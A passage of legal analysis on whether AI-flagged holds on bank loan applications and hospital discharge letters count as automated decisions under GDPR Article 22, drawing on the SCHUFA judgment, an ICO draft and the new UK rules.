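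The bank can reply that the hold only affects when an officer will look at the application. In SCHUFA, a low score led to refusal in almost every case, whereas this flag sent the application to an officer, who decided in the applicant's favour. If every delay counted as a decision, Article 22 would cover ordinary queues. It would also be odd if the law made it harder to send doubtful cases to a person. The bank can partly rely on the ICO's draft too, under which a system that merely applies a simple rule set by a human isn't making its own decision. That would cover a hold for a missing payslip, but hardly one placed because an AI judged that a payslip looks wrong.

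SCHUFA doesn't settle the question, because the court wasn't dealing with a temporary hold. The applicant's argument seems stronger when the hold outlasts a deadline, and the bank's seems stronger when an officer looks at the flag the same day. Even if the holds don't count as automated decisions, the officers' later refusals may, if the officers draw strongly on the flag. They would be doing so if, for example, an audit found that only 30% of flags were right, yet officers refused 95% of the flagged applications and a much smaller share of comparable unflagged ones.

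British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it. Its consequences would also be different in Britain, because the new rules there generally allow solely automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data. A hospital whose software holds discharge letters for hours before anyone looks at them could therefore find it harder to comply than the bank would, if the hold counts as a decision about the patient. The bank and the hospital could avoid much of this difficulty by having a person examine each serious flag before the hold begins, or soon enough afterwards that the applicant or patient loses nothing by waiting.
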